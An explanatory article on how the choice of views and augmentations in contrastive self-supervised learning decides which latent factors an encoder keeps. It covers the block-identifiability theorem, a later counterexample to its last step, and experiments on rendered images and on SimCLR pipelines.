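# How far views and augmentations decide which latent factors self-supervised learners share

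## Views, latent factors and what it means for two learners to share one

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. In one common form, the network receives two versions of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph, and training adjusts it until it produces nearly the same representation for both. A representation is a list of numbers that describes the input. Engineers then reuse the representation for other jobs, such as recognising objects or estimating depth. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, credit the approach with many recent advances in language, vision and image-text models.

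Two networks can go through this process separately, with different rules for making the two versions. It is an open question which aspects of the images both networks learn to represent, and what decides this.

### Two learners and three factors

In a hypothetical large collection of computer-drawn images, each image shows a single object, and only the object's shape, position in the frame and hue vary. These are latent factors, meaning unobserved variables that helped to generate the data. A learner receives only the pixels, never the values of these factors. Reizinger and colleagues compare the process behind such images to a virtual renderer that takes the latent factors as inputs and produces a picture. Identifiability theory is about when someone who has only the pictures can recover the inputs.

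A view is one version of an example that the learner receives. The view scheme is the rule for making or collecting pairs of views, including how strong and how frequent each change is. A positive pair is two views that the learner must represent alike or predict from each other. The encoder is the network that maps an observation to its representation. Views can come from editing an image, but Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, also list the brightness and colour channels of one picture, different moments of a video, photographs with sounds, and text with its context.

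The first learner in the example, the colour learner, trains with colour distortion. Its view scheme makes two copies of an image and randomly shifts the colours of each, so the object has the same shape and position in both views but a different hue. The second, the crop learner, trains with crops. Its view scheme cuts two random windows out of an image and enlarges each to the full frame, so the object keeps its shape and hue but appears in a different place.

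Content is the set of latent factors that are the same in both views of every positive pair, and style is the set that can differ. The terms come from *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues. A renderer $f$ turns content $c$ and style $s$ into an image $x = f(c, s)$, and the second view is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$, with the same content and possibly new style. A style factor does not have to change in every pair, so a hue that shifts in one pair out of ten is still style. Whether a factor is content or style depends on the view scheme, not on the factor's importance, so hue is style for the colour learner and content for the crop learner.

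In a richer version of this comparison, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, with known positions, rotations and hues. They trained encoders under different view schemes and tried to predict each factor from the representation. They scored position and hue with $R^2$, the share of a factor's variation that the representation accounts for, where 1 is all of it. For shape, they used a linear classifier over the seven kinds of object.

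| Factor of the object | Role under colour distortion | Measured score | Role under crops | Measured score (large crops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | content | 0.42 | content | 0.28 |
| Position | content | 0.61 | style | 0.09 |
| Hue | style | 0.10 | content | 0.87 |

Position and hue swap roles between the two learners, as the definitions predict. Shape should be content for both, but it was hard to read from either representation, judged against the score of about 0.14 expected from guessing among seven equally common classes. The score rose to 0.97 with large crops and colour distortion, and to 1.00 with small crops and colour distortion. It was also 1.00 when von Kügelgen and colleagues re-rendered the scene with new hues or new positions instead of editing the image. The problem therefore seems to come from the pixel-level edits, which do not change one factor cleanly. They also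 concluded that it can be hard to design edits that leave specific factors invariant. The simple version of the example, in which both learners keep shape, is an idealisation.

### The contrastive loss

Making positive pairs similar is not enough to train an encoder, because an encoder that gave every image the same representation would do it perfectly. Contrastive learning avoids this collapse by adding negatives, which are other examples that the encoder must keep apart from the pair. The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE. As *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) recounts, van den Oord and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as the penalty in a classification task, where the right answer is the positive sample and the wrong answers are the negatives. For an encoder $g$ whose outputs all have length 1, a positive pair $(x, y)$ and $M$ negatives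 $x_i^-$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{g(x)\cdot g(y)/\tau}}{e^{g(x)\cdot g(y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{g(x_i^-)\cdot g(y)/\tau}}\right].$$

The dot product $g(x)\cdot g(y)$ is 1 when two representations coincide and falls as they move apart. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The fraction acts as the probability of picking the true partner out of $M+1$ candidates. A collapsed encoder gives all the candidates the same representation, so this probability is only $1/(M+1)$.

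Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved what happens as the number of negatives grows without limit. After subtraction of the constant $\log M$, the loss approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[g(x)\cdot g(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{g(x^-)\cdot g(x)/\tau}\big]\Big].$$

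The first term, alignment, reaches its minimum exactly when both views in every positive pair get the same representation. The second, the spread term, reaches its minimum when the representations cover the sphere uniformly, if an encoder that achieves this exists. For example, suppose the representations are points on a circle and $\tau = 0.5$. For a collapsed encoder, the two terms sum to $-2 + 2 = 0$. The sum is about $+0.82$ for an encoder that spreads images evenly around the circle but places the two views of a pair independently. It is about $-1.18$ for one that spreads the images evenly and keeps each pair together, which makes this the only one of the three with a lower loss than the collapsed encoder.

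The spread term can also be understood through entropy, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. Wang and Isola showed that, on a finite dataset, the term equals a constant minus a standard estimate of the representation's entropy, so lowering the term raises the estimated entropy. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reaches a similar account by a different method, describing uniformity as entropy-driven dispersion among solutions that are already well aligned.

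Experiments support the need for both terms. Wang and Isola trained encoders on STL-10, a standard set of photographs, and those trained with far more weight on alignment than on spread gave every input the same vector. They also trained a badly tuned encoder further, and its accuracy fell when they optimised only one term but rose steadily when they optimised both.

For the colour learner, alignment removes hue, because a representation that varied with hue would separate positive pairs. The spread term then favours keeping the other factors that distinguish images, which are shape and position. By the same reasoning, the crop learner keeps shape and hue. This argument assumes that the representation has enough dimensions. On a circle, the colour learner could spread the images evenly using horizontal position alone, and so reach the lowest possible loss without representing shape.

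*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this limit as distribution matching. With unlimited negatives, minimising InfoNCE fits the model's distribution over partners for an image to the distribution that generated the positive pairs. The view scheme therefore enters the objective directly, because it helps determine the distribution the model has to fit.

Some methods prevent collapse without negative pairs. BYOL and SimSiam update their two encoders asymmetrically, and Barlow Twins penalises redundant outputs. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) compares another group, the Gaussian regularisers, with InfoNCE and bounds how far they can end up from InfoNCE's optimum.

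### Agreeing with each other and matching the world

"The two models share a factor" can mean that the models agree with each other, so that a simple translation carries one representation onto the other, or that each of them matches the same latent factor of the process that generated the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) named and defined these two properties separately in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*.

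Statistical identifiability concerns agreement. Take all the training runs of a model that reach the lowest possible expected loss. The model is statistically identifiable, up to a class $\mathcal{H}$ of transformations and an error $\epsilon$, if for any two such runs with encoders $g$ and $g'$ some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\lVert g - h \circ g' \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

Structural identifiability brings in the world. Write $u(x)$ for the values of the latent factors behind observation $x$. Every optimal run must now satisfy

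$$\lVert h \circ g - u \rVert \le \epsilon$$

for some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$. The translation $h$ is there because a factor has no single correct notation. Red-green-blue values and hue-saturation-brightness values describe the same colour, and Reizinger and colleagues use that case to explain why the theory treats equivalent descriptions as one. The class $\mathcal{H}$ might hold only rotations, reflections and shifts, or any invertible linear map. A larger class makes the claim weaker.

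Learners can agree on a result that does not match the world. The simplest example Nelson and colleagues give is ordinary linear regression on data that do not follow a line. Suppose $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every analyst who fits a straight line to enough of these data gets the same one, $y = x - 1/6$, which is the line nearest to the curve but not the curve itself.

The second case is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of its input. The visible part rarely determines the hidden part completely, so reconstruction is imperfect. Separate runs can still learn the same representation, but it corresponds only to an approximation of the process that generated the data.

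If every run lies close to the true factors, any two runs do lie close to each other, because one can translate from the first run to the factors and then to the second run. Nelson and colleagues prove that errors of at most $\delta$ against the factors give errors of at most $2C\delta$ between runs, where $C$ bounds how much the translations can stretch distances. Unrestricted linear translations have no such bound, so the result guarantees little for them.

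Tests on real models can usually check only the first property, because the true factors are unknown. Nelson and colleagues took pairs of separately trained models, fitted the best transformation from one model's representations to the other's, and measured the average remaining gap as a fraction of the width of the representation space. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the gap was 0.150 after the best rigid transformation and 0.131 after the best linear one. The gaps were smaller for masked autoencoders (0.104 to 0.109 rigid, 0.036 to 0.048 linear) and larger for two image classifiers (0.206 rigid, 0.175 linear). The measurements used the models' own training data, which probably overstates the agreement. Even with a gap of zero, both models could have learned the same approximation to the true factors rather than the factors themselves.

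The definition of statistical identifiability covers repeated runs of one recipe. The colour learner and the crop learner follow different recipes, so the definition gives no reason to expect them to agree. A structural result, however, allows a comparison. If the colour learner matches shape and position, the crop learner matches shape and hue, and the three factors vary independently, then the two learners share only shape. Block-identifiability theorems establish such matches for groups of factors under stated conditions.

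### What decides which factors two learners share

Tian and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the choice of views "controls the information the representation captures", and they pointed out that a representation invariant to time is useless for telling the time of day. On this account, the designer decides what is captured, and two learners would share the factors that both view schemes hold fixed. Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Morningstar and colleagues, who found that the choice of augmentations mattered more than the choice of self-supervised method. That comparison measured classification accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so it is only indirect evidence about which factors two models share.

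The other position is that the structure of the world determines what there is to learn, and that good learners find it however they are trained. Under the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a similar claim about the high-level concepts of a wide variety of minds. Reizinger and colleagues take the convergence seriously but say that its proponents have no conclusive mathematical account of when and why it happens. They add that self-supervised representations are often, but not always, similar.

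Much of the evidence fits both positions. If two laboratories train with crops and colour distortion, close agreement between their models could come from the common view scheme or from the world. Changing the view scheme while keeping the data the same can distinguish the positions. The shared factors should change with the scheme if views determine them, whereas the differences should shrink as the models improve if the world does.

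Anyone who has to predict, check or arrange what two models share faces a series of tasks, in roughly this order:

1. Establish what the block-identifiability theorem guarantees, and on what conditions.
2. Read off an augmentation pipeline which factors it holds fixed.
3. Combine two such readings into a prediction of what the two learners share.
4. Correct the prediction for information that augmentation fails to remove.
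5. Find the equivalent invariances in models that predict masked or hidden parts of their input.
6. Extend the analysis to pairs that the world supplies, such as neighbouring video frames or images with captions.
7. Choose or learn views that yield the factors one wants.
8. Measure what two trained models in fact share.
9. Judge, with those measurements, the claim that contrastive learners converge on one representation.
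10. Ask which views lead to concepts like those that people use.
11. Decide how much of the natural abstraction hypothesis survives if representations depend on views.

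## What the block-identifiability theorem guarantees

The colour learner's loss favours a representation that ignores hue and keeps whatever else distinguishes the images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem. They concluded that, under their assumptions, an encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss depends only on the content factors and retains all the information about them. Later work found encoders that reach the lowest loss while confusing some content values with others, so the claim about retaining content needs an extra condition, though the claim about discarding style still stands.

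### The model and the definition

The theorem uses the renderer model, with views $x = f(c, s)$ and $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$. The latent factors form a vector $z = (c, s)$ of $n$ real numbers, $n_c$ for content and $n_s$ for style, with a probability density $p_z$. The view scheme makes the second view by picking a random subset $A$ of the style factors and changing only those, to new values that may depend on the old ones. The theorem also covers schemes that edit both views, as most practical pipelines do. The two views then differ in every factor that either edit changed.

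Real augmentations edit pixels rather than latent factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues connect the two by inverting the renderer $f$. If an edit $t$ turns an image $x$ into $t(x)$, the new factors are $f^{-1}(t(x))$. This works only if the renderer could have produced the edited image, and they acknowledge that often it could not. Colour distortion, for example, creates combinations of colours that a renderer with a single hue setting per object cannot produce.

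An encoder $g$ block-identifies the content if, for some invertible function $h$,

$$g(x) = h(c).$$

Style does not appear on the right-hand side, so a change of style alone cannot change the representation. Because $h$ is invertible, anyone who knew $h$ could recover every content factor from the representation. The theory covers only continuous factors, so in the running example "shape" must mean something like how elongated the object is, not whether it is a teapot or a hare.

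### The conditions

**The renderer is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.** Without invertibility, two settings of the factors can give the same picture. For example, a plain sphere looks the same however it is rotated, so no encoder could recover its rotation. Smoothness matters because the proof uses derivatives.

**The latent density is smooth and positive almost everywhere.** This means the data cover all combinations of factor values in the latent space. The factors can still be correlated, so elongated objects may usually be red. But if hue were an exact function of shape, the data would never contain the same shape in two different hues. A representation that depends on hue could then equally be described as depending on shape.

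**Every style factor sometimes changes, and can change freely near its current value.** Each style factor must belong to at least one subset $A$ that the scheme picks with positive probability. For any current values of the factors in $A$, the new values must have positive density throughout some open region around them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' earlier workshop poster required positive density over almost the whole range. The weaker condition is enough because, for example, if no small shift in hue changes a representation, then the representation is constant over all hues.

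If augmentations don't meet this condition, an encoder may still keep information about the factors they change. For example, if a hypothetical scheme always shifts hue by exactly half the colour wheel, an encoder could record which pair of opposite colours the hue belongs to, because the shift never changes the pair. Similarly, if a scheme moves objects by a random distance but always equally far right and up, an encoder can keep the difference between horizontal and vertical position without harming alignment, because that difference stays the same. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that real image edits tend to change several factors in a correlated way, which may violate the condition.

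The theorem defines content as the factors that are exactly the same in both views. If no augmentation alters the background, the background is content, and the theorem predicts that the encoder will keep it, even if the designer considers it irrelevant. A factor that the designer wants to keep is style if it changes even slightly between views.

Exact equality across views is a demanding standard. If a view scheme perturbs every factor a little, no content is left and the theorem does not apply. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) traces a similar idea to Gács and Körner, who asked in 1973 what two variables have in common, meaning a quantity that can be computed from either one alone. Under most distributions of practical interest, the two variables have nothing in common in this sense.

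**The designer knows the number of content factors.** The encoder in the theorem has exactly $n_c$ outputs. With fewer outputs, it cannot hold all the content, and von Kügelgen and colleagues found that it learned a lower-dimensional mixture. With more, it used the spare capacity for style. The entropy term explains this use of style. A representation that depends on two content factors but has three outputs occupies a surface inside a cube, so its differential entropy is minus infinity. Adding a little style fills the cube but slightly worsens alignment. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) removes this condition by using content selectors, which pick out the outputs that a set of views should share.

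### Three versions of the result

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved the result for three kinds of training. All three require the same conditions on the data but prevent collapse in different ways.

| Version | What training fits | What prevents collapse | Main obstacle in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | A model of how image pairs arise, with separate content and style parts | The model must match the distribution of image pairs | Such models scale poorly to complex images |
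| Invertible encoder | An encoder with $n$ outputs, of which only the first $n_c$ must agree across views | Invertibility preserves all information | The architecture must be invertible |
| Alignment plus entropy | Any smooth encoder with $n_c$ outputs between 0 and 1 | The outputs must have maximum entropy | Training must estimate entropy from a finite sample |

In the generative version, the encoder is the inverse of the fitted renderer. This version is relevant to some variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate data from latent variables. The invertible-encoder version is simpler to state because its only objective is alignment on $n_c$ outputs.

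The entropy version is the closest to common practice. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2\big] - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is differential entropy. Alignment alone would not be enough even if it somehow avoided complete collapse. Karakasis and Saad point out that functions of two views can agree perfectly while recovering only a coarser version of what the views share. For the colour learner, an encoder that recorded only horizontal position would have perfect alignment. The entropy term penalises it because its outputs do not fill the available space.

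Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this version to justify InfoNCE, whose limit with unlimited negatives resembles alignment plus entropy. However, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, derived the large-batch limit of a contrastive loss for images and captions and found that it need not have the same minimisers as the entropy loss. The spread term in a contrastive loss estimates entropy with a kernel of fixed width, so the estimate stays blurred however many negatives there are. Strictly, the theorem therefore applies to an idealised loss similar to InfoNCE, rather than to InfoNCE itself.

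The theorem's connection to other methods is even looser. The optimal encoder that von Kügelgen and colleagues construct in their proof also minimises the Barlow Twins loss, but that loss may have other minimisers. They leave open whether BYOL and SimSiam indirectly maximise entropy.

### The proof for alignment plus entropy

The proof starts by showing that no encoder can have a loss below 0. The alignment term is at least 0, and the entropy of a variable on the unit cube, which the loss subtracts, is at most 0. Only the uniform distribution reaches that maximum.

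To show that some encoder reaches 0, von Kügelgen and colleagues build one. It inverts the renderer to recover $c$ and then spreads the content evenly over the cube with the Darmois construction, which replaces each factor by its rank among the values possible given the earlier factors:

$$d_i(c) = P(C_i \le c_i \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}).$$

For example, let $c_1$ be an object's horizontal position, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $c_2$ be its vertical position, spread evenly between 0 and $c_1$. An object at $(0.8, 0.2)$ gets the new coordinates $(0.8, 0.25)$, because 0.2 is a quarter of the way from 0 to 0.8. This maps the triangle of original positions to coordinates spread evenly over the unit square, so their entropy is 0. Both views in a pair have the same content and so get the same coordinates, which makes the alignment term 0 and the total loss 0.

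Every encoder with the lowest loss must therefore achieve 0 on both terms. Such an encoder gives the two views the same representation in all but a negligible share of pairs, and its outputs are uniformly distributed.

The next step is to show that such an encoder cannot depend on style. Suppose that, for some object, one of its outputs changed with hue around 0.4. Because the encoder and the renderer are smooth, that output would rise or fall steadily over a small interval, say from 0.35 to 0.45. Two views of the object with hues 0.37 and 0.43 would then get different representations. By continuity, so would all sufficiently similar pairs, including those with slightly different shapes and positions.

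Such pairs occur because the density condition ensures that the data include objects close to this one, and the style condition ensures that the scheme sometimes changes hue slightly. If hue changes only together with brightness, the argument still works as long as the two can vary freely near their current values, because some pairs then differ in hue while brightness barely changes. The mismatched pairs have positive probability, so the alignment term is above 0, which contradicts the previous step. The same argument rules out dependence on style in the generative and invertible-encoder versions.

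The representation now depends on content alone, $g(x) = h(c)$, but von Kügelgen and colleagues still have to show that $h$ is invertible. They use a proposition from Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) that a differentiable map between simply connected spaces (spaces in which every loop can be shrunk to a point) is one-to-one and onto if it carries one positive, finite density to another. The content density and the uniform density are both positive and finite, so $h$ should be invertible.

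### A gap in the last step

In a revised version of their paper, Cai and colleagues gave a counterexample to this last step with at least two content factors. The step does hold for a single, uniformly distributed factor. A smooth function can give two values the same output only if it reverses direction somewhere between them, and its outputs then concentrate near the turning point, so they cannot be uniform.

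With two factors, the function can wind instead of turning. Cai and colleagues start with content spread evenly over the unit square and wrap the square $k$ times around a disc. The first factor sets the distance from the centre and the second sets the angle. They then reshape the disc into a square. For $k = 2$, the resulting map satisfies

$$h(c_1, c_2) = h(c_1, c_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

If $c_2$ is vertical position, objects at heights 0.2 and 0.7 get the same representation. The outputs are still uniform, because each half of the original square covers the whole output at half the density, and the two densities add. An encoder that uses this map has perfect alignment and maximum entropy, so its loss is 0, even though the two heights can't be told apart from its output.

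Recovery still holds locally. The representation depends only on content, and $h$ is invertible in a small neighbourhood of almost every content value. Slight changes in content therefore change the representation, but widely separated content values may have the same representation. Cai and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for full recovery: the content space is connected, the Jacobian determinant of $h$ (the factor by which it locally stretches volume) is never 0, and $h$ is proper, meaning that the inputs it maps into any compact set also form a compact set. The winding map fails this condition because it is not proper.

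The generative and invertible-encoder versions avoid the problem because they assume invertibility instead of inferring it from uniformity. The gap does affect *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023), which extends the same proof to views from different renderers, such as images and captions, and ends with the same inference from uniformity to invertibility. Cai and colleagues claimed full recovery in an earlier version of their paper but withdrew the claim.

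The winding map is hand-built, and it is unclear whether ordinary training would find one. In Cai and colleagues' simulation with independent factors, a small network could predict the retained factors from the representation with $R^2$ close to 1, which would be impossible if the representation had merged distant values. The gap still matters for comparing models, because two encoders could have the same content and the lowest possible loss but merge different values, and then no function could translate either representation into the other.

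### Augmentation as an intervention on style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also give the model a causal interpretation. Content arises from background causes $u_c$, and style arises from content together with separate background causes $u_s$:

$$c = f_c(u_c), \qquad s = f_s(c, u_s).$$

Content can influence style, as when an animal's species influences the colour of its fur. An augmentation keeps the background causes of the original image but replaces the mechanism for style with a new one, $\tilde{f}_s(c, u_s, u_A)$, where $u_A$ is the randomness of the edit. This is a soft intervention, which changes how a variable arises instead of setting it to a fixed value. The second view is a counterfactual image that shows how the same scene would have looked with a different style and everything else equal.

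On this reading, content may cause style, but not the reverse. Species can influence fur colour, because changing the colour does not change the species. If colour influenced species, intervening on colour would also change the species, and the two views would no longer have the same content.

The proof uses only the equality of content across views and the conditions on the densities. It does not depend on the causal order, although that order helps explain why content stays fixed. Cai and colleagues make this explicit by allowing any causal structure among the factors that images and captions can share. They also distinguish an edit to an observation from an intervention on a factor. If light levels influence which animals are active, changing the light in a forest would change which animals appear, but darkening a photograph leaves the animal where it is. A factor can therefore stay the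 same across an edited pair even if it depends causally on the factor that the edit changes.

If species is the content and fur colour the style, a representation that depends only on species can still predict fur colour well, because the two are correlated. Cai and colleagues therefore describe the exclusion of style as functional, meaning that the representation does not change with style once content is fixed, but it may still predict style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation. So a probe that predicts hue from the colour learner's representation would not refute the theorem unless hue were independent of the content.

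### The world's part and the view scheme's part

Even with full recovery, the theorem identifies content only as a block. If the content is elongation $a$ and horizontal position $b$, one optimal encoder could output a rescaled version of each, and another could output two nonlinear mixtures of both. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) contrasts this with component-wise identification, in which each coordinate matches one factor. It also explains that prediction cannot determine the coordinates, because an invertible mixing of the representation does not change what the whole vector can predict. So no single output has to correspond to position, and a linear readout of position may do badly even though the representation contains that information. Results in which every factor varies between views can recover individual factors, but they require stronger assumptions, such as independence.

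The theorem also separates two influences on the representation. The renderer $f$, the density $p_z$ and the candidate factors come from the world. If every object in a collection is grey, no view scheme can make a learner represent hue. The view scheme selects among the candidate factors through the subsets it changes and the new values it gives them.

The selected factors need not have everyday names. Under the scheme that moves objects equally far right and up, neither coordinate is content. But if we describe an object's location by the difference and sum of its coordinates, the difference is content, the sum is style, and the scheme can meet all the conditions of the theorem. We can choose whether to treat "horizontal position" or "horizontal minus vertical position" as a latent factor of a scene, but the scheme determines which quantities stay fixed across its views.

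## Reading the invariant factors off an augmentation pipeline

The theorem starts from a known set of content factors. A designer starts from an augmentation pipeline, which is a list of random edits with their settings, and has to work out what it holds fixed. This takes four steps:

1. Write down every edit with its settings, including edits hidden inside other edits. Random cropping, for example, often comes with resizing and a mirror flip.
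2. List the candidate factors. The list should include factors nobody cares about, such as the hue of the background, and relations between factors, such as the difference between two hues.
3. For each edit and each factor, ask whether any permitted setting would make the factor differ between the two views. An edit that changes both views identically does not count.
4. Classify a factor as content only if no edit in the pipeline ever changes it.

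### A worked pipeline

In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced SimCLR, a contrastive method that crops, flips, recolours and blurs images. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) gives the usual settings for three of these edits. The crop covers between 8% and 100% of the image, with a width-to-height ratio between 3/4 and 4/3. The flip mirrors half of the images, and the colour jitter varies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The table below assumes that the object stays inside the crop. It also includes rotation by multiples of 90 degrees, which Chen and colleagues tested but left out of their final pipeline.

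| Factor | Crop and resize | Flip | Colour jitter | Blur | Rotation | Status without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | – | – | – | – | – | content |
| Position in the frame | changes | changes | – | – | changes | style |
| Apparent size | changes | – | – | – | – | style |
| Ratio of width to height | changes | – | – | – | changes | style |
| Facing left or right | – | changes | – | – | changes | style |
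| Which way is up | – | – | – | – | changes | content |
| Hue of the object | – | – | changes | – | – | style |
| Hue relative to the background | – | – | – | – | – | content, unless a view turns grey |
| Sharpness of fine detail | changes | – | – | changes | – | style |

An object's ratio of width to height is style because the pipeline squeezes or stretches every crop into a square. If the crop has a width-to-height ratio of 4/3, an object twice as wide as it is tall ends up only 1.5 times as wide as it is tall. Training therefore encourages the encoder to discard elongation, although most people would call it part of an object's shape.

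When jitter is used alone, relative hue is content because jitter shifts all the hues in a picture by the same amount. A red object on a green background may become orange on bluish green, but the two hues stay the same distance apart on the colour wheel. SimCLR's full colour distortion also turns some views grey, which removes relative hue as well.

The settings of the augmentations matter as much as which augmentations are used. A crop that keeps 8% of the image can miss the object completely, and then the two views need not share any information about it. Strictly, even the object's class is then no longer content.

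### A test with known factors

The table treats each edit as a change to named factors, but the edits operate on pixels. To test how accurate such readings are, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered images with seven kinds of object. Each image shows an object above the ground, lit by a spotlight somewhere on a half-circle around the scene. Besides the kind of object, ten continuous factors determine the image: three coordinates for the object's position, three angles for its rotation, the position of the spotlight, and the hues of the object, the ground and the spotlight. The kind of object and the surroundings vary independently, but the object's position, rotation and hue depend on them. A hare's hue, for example, tends towards the average of the ground and spotlight hues, as a form of camouflage.

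Von Kügelgen and colleagues used InfoNCE to train a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an extra layer on top. They gave this encoder eight outputs under every view scheme, because the number of content factors varies between schemes, and found that the results mostly did not depend on the number of outputs. They made views either by editing pixels or by changing the latent factors directly. For a direct change, they drew new values around the old ones and took the existing rendered image whose factors were closest to the new values. Continuous factors that should have stayed fixed may therefore have shifted slightly.

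The scores below are averages over three runs. Large crops cover 80–100% of the image and small crops cover 8–100%.

| How the views differ | Kind of object | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Direct change of hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
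| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Direct change of positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Direct change of positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
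| Rotation of the image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Direct change of rotations | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.28 |

The augmentations in a pipeline predict fairly well which groups of factors are invariant. Colour distortion removes hue from the learned representation, as does changing hue directly. Cropping on its own removes position. Large crops leave the hues of the object and the background almost intact, but small crops preserve only the background hue, probably because they often cut the object off.

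A middling score does not always show that the encoder kept a factor. In this dataset, the kind of object partly determines its hue and rotation, and the published settings imply that the kind alone predicts each with an $R^2$ of about 0.3. The object-hue score after direct changes of hue is 0.30, about what an encoder would get if it discarded hue but kept the kind of object. The score is lower under colour distortion (0.10), where the encoder also represents the kind of object poorly.

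Rotating an image can change several factors at once, because it also moves the object and the spotlight within the picture. The score for spotlight position was only 0.23 under image rotation, compared with 0.90 when only the object rotated. A designer who used image rotation to make an encoder ignore orientation would also lose much of the information about position.

### Factors that stay fixed but go unlearned

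A factor can stay fixed in every positive pair without being learned. The kind of object, for example, should be content in every row of the table except those with small crops, because no other edit can change it. It scored 0.97 under large crops with colour distortion and 1.00 under direct changes of hue, but only 0.28 to 0.42 under colour distortion, large crops or image rotation alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that the encoder relies on shortcuts in those cases.

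Direct changes do not solve the problem for every factor. Spotlight hue scored 0.00 under direct changes of position and of rotation, although neither is meant to affect it. Under direct changes of hue, the object's third position coordinate scored only 0.15. Von Kügelgen and colleagues called this result inexplicable, since all three coordinates should be content. The coordinate scored 0.88 in the layer before the output, so the network had extracted it but lost most of it in the final layer.

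There are also errors in the other direction. Crops should make position style, and large crops alone reduced its score to 0.09, but adding colour distortion raised it to 0.59. The kind of object and the spotlight position help to predict two of the coordinates, but not the third, which scored 0.68. One possible reason is that a crop changes the object's position in the frame but not its position relative to the ground and the light, and the dataset records the latter. A designer who listed these two positions as separate factors would expect only position in the frame to disappear.

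Adding an augmentation can restore a factor that the shorter pipeline removed. When von Kügelgen and colleagues added image rotation to small crops and colour distortion, the linear readout score for background hue rose from 0.00 to 0.34. This conflicts with the four-step reading, under which a longer pipeline can only turn content into style.

The loss can also affect which factors a model keeps, even when the view scheme is the same. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Barlow Twins and found mostly similar results, with a large exception for small crops with colour distortion. There, background hue scored 0.85 at the usual weight on redundancy reduction, compared with 0.02 for InfoNCE. The score fell to 0.16 when they raised the weight tenfold.

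A further test used MPI3D-real, a collection of over a million small photographs of objects on a robotic arm. Switching from colour distortion to large crops raised the score for background colour from 0.09 to 1.00 and lowered the score for vertical position from 0.42 to 0.08, the same trend as in the rendered images. Object shape scored near zero under every scheme, but this is only weak evidence that the networks failed to learn it, because even a network trained on labelled, unedited images reached only 0.25.

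### Evidence from photographs

The latent factors of ordinary photographs are unknown, so researchers have to infer from task performance which ones an encoder keeps or discards. Chen and colleagues compared augmentations singly and in pairs on ImageNet, scoring each encoder by how well a linear classifier could recognise objects from its representation. Because ImageNet pictures differ in size, they first cropped and resized every image, then applied the augmentations being tested to only one of the two views. Changing only one view lowered accuracy overall, but they argued that it should not much affect the comparison.

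No single augmentation produced a good representation, even though the networks could match positive pairs almost perfectly. Combining augmentations made the matching harder but the representation much better, and the combination of random cropping and colour distortion stood out. Chen and colleagues conjectured that crops alone fail because two patches of one photograph usually have similar colours. They showed that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart, so a network could match patches without recognising any objects. The results on rendered images fit this account, since crops alone gave a perfect score for background hue and a poor one for the kind of object.

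Stronger colour distortion also raised accuracy in SimCLR's pipeline, from 59.6% at one-eighth strength to 63.2% at full strength, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. For networks trained with labels, the same increase in colour distortion lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. In contrastive learning, the choice of augmentations has to determine many of the distinctions that labels would otherwise specify.

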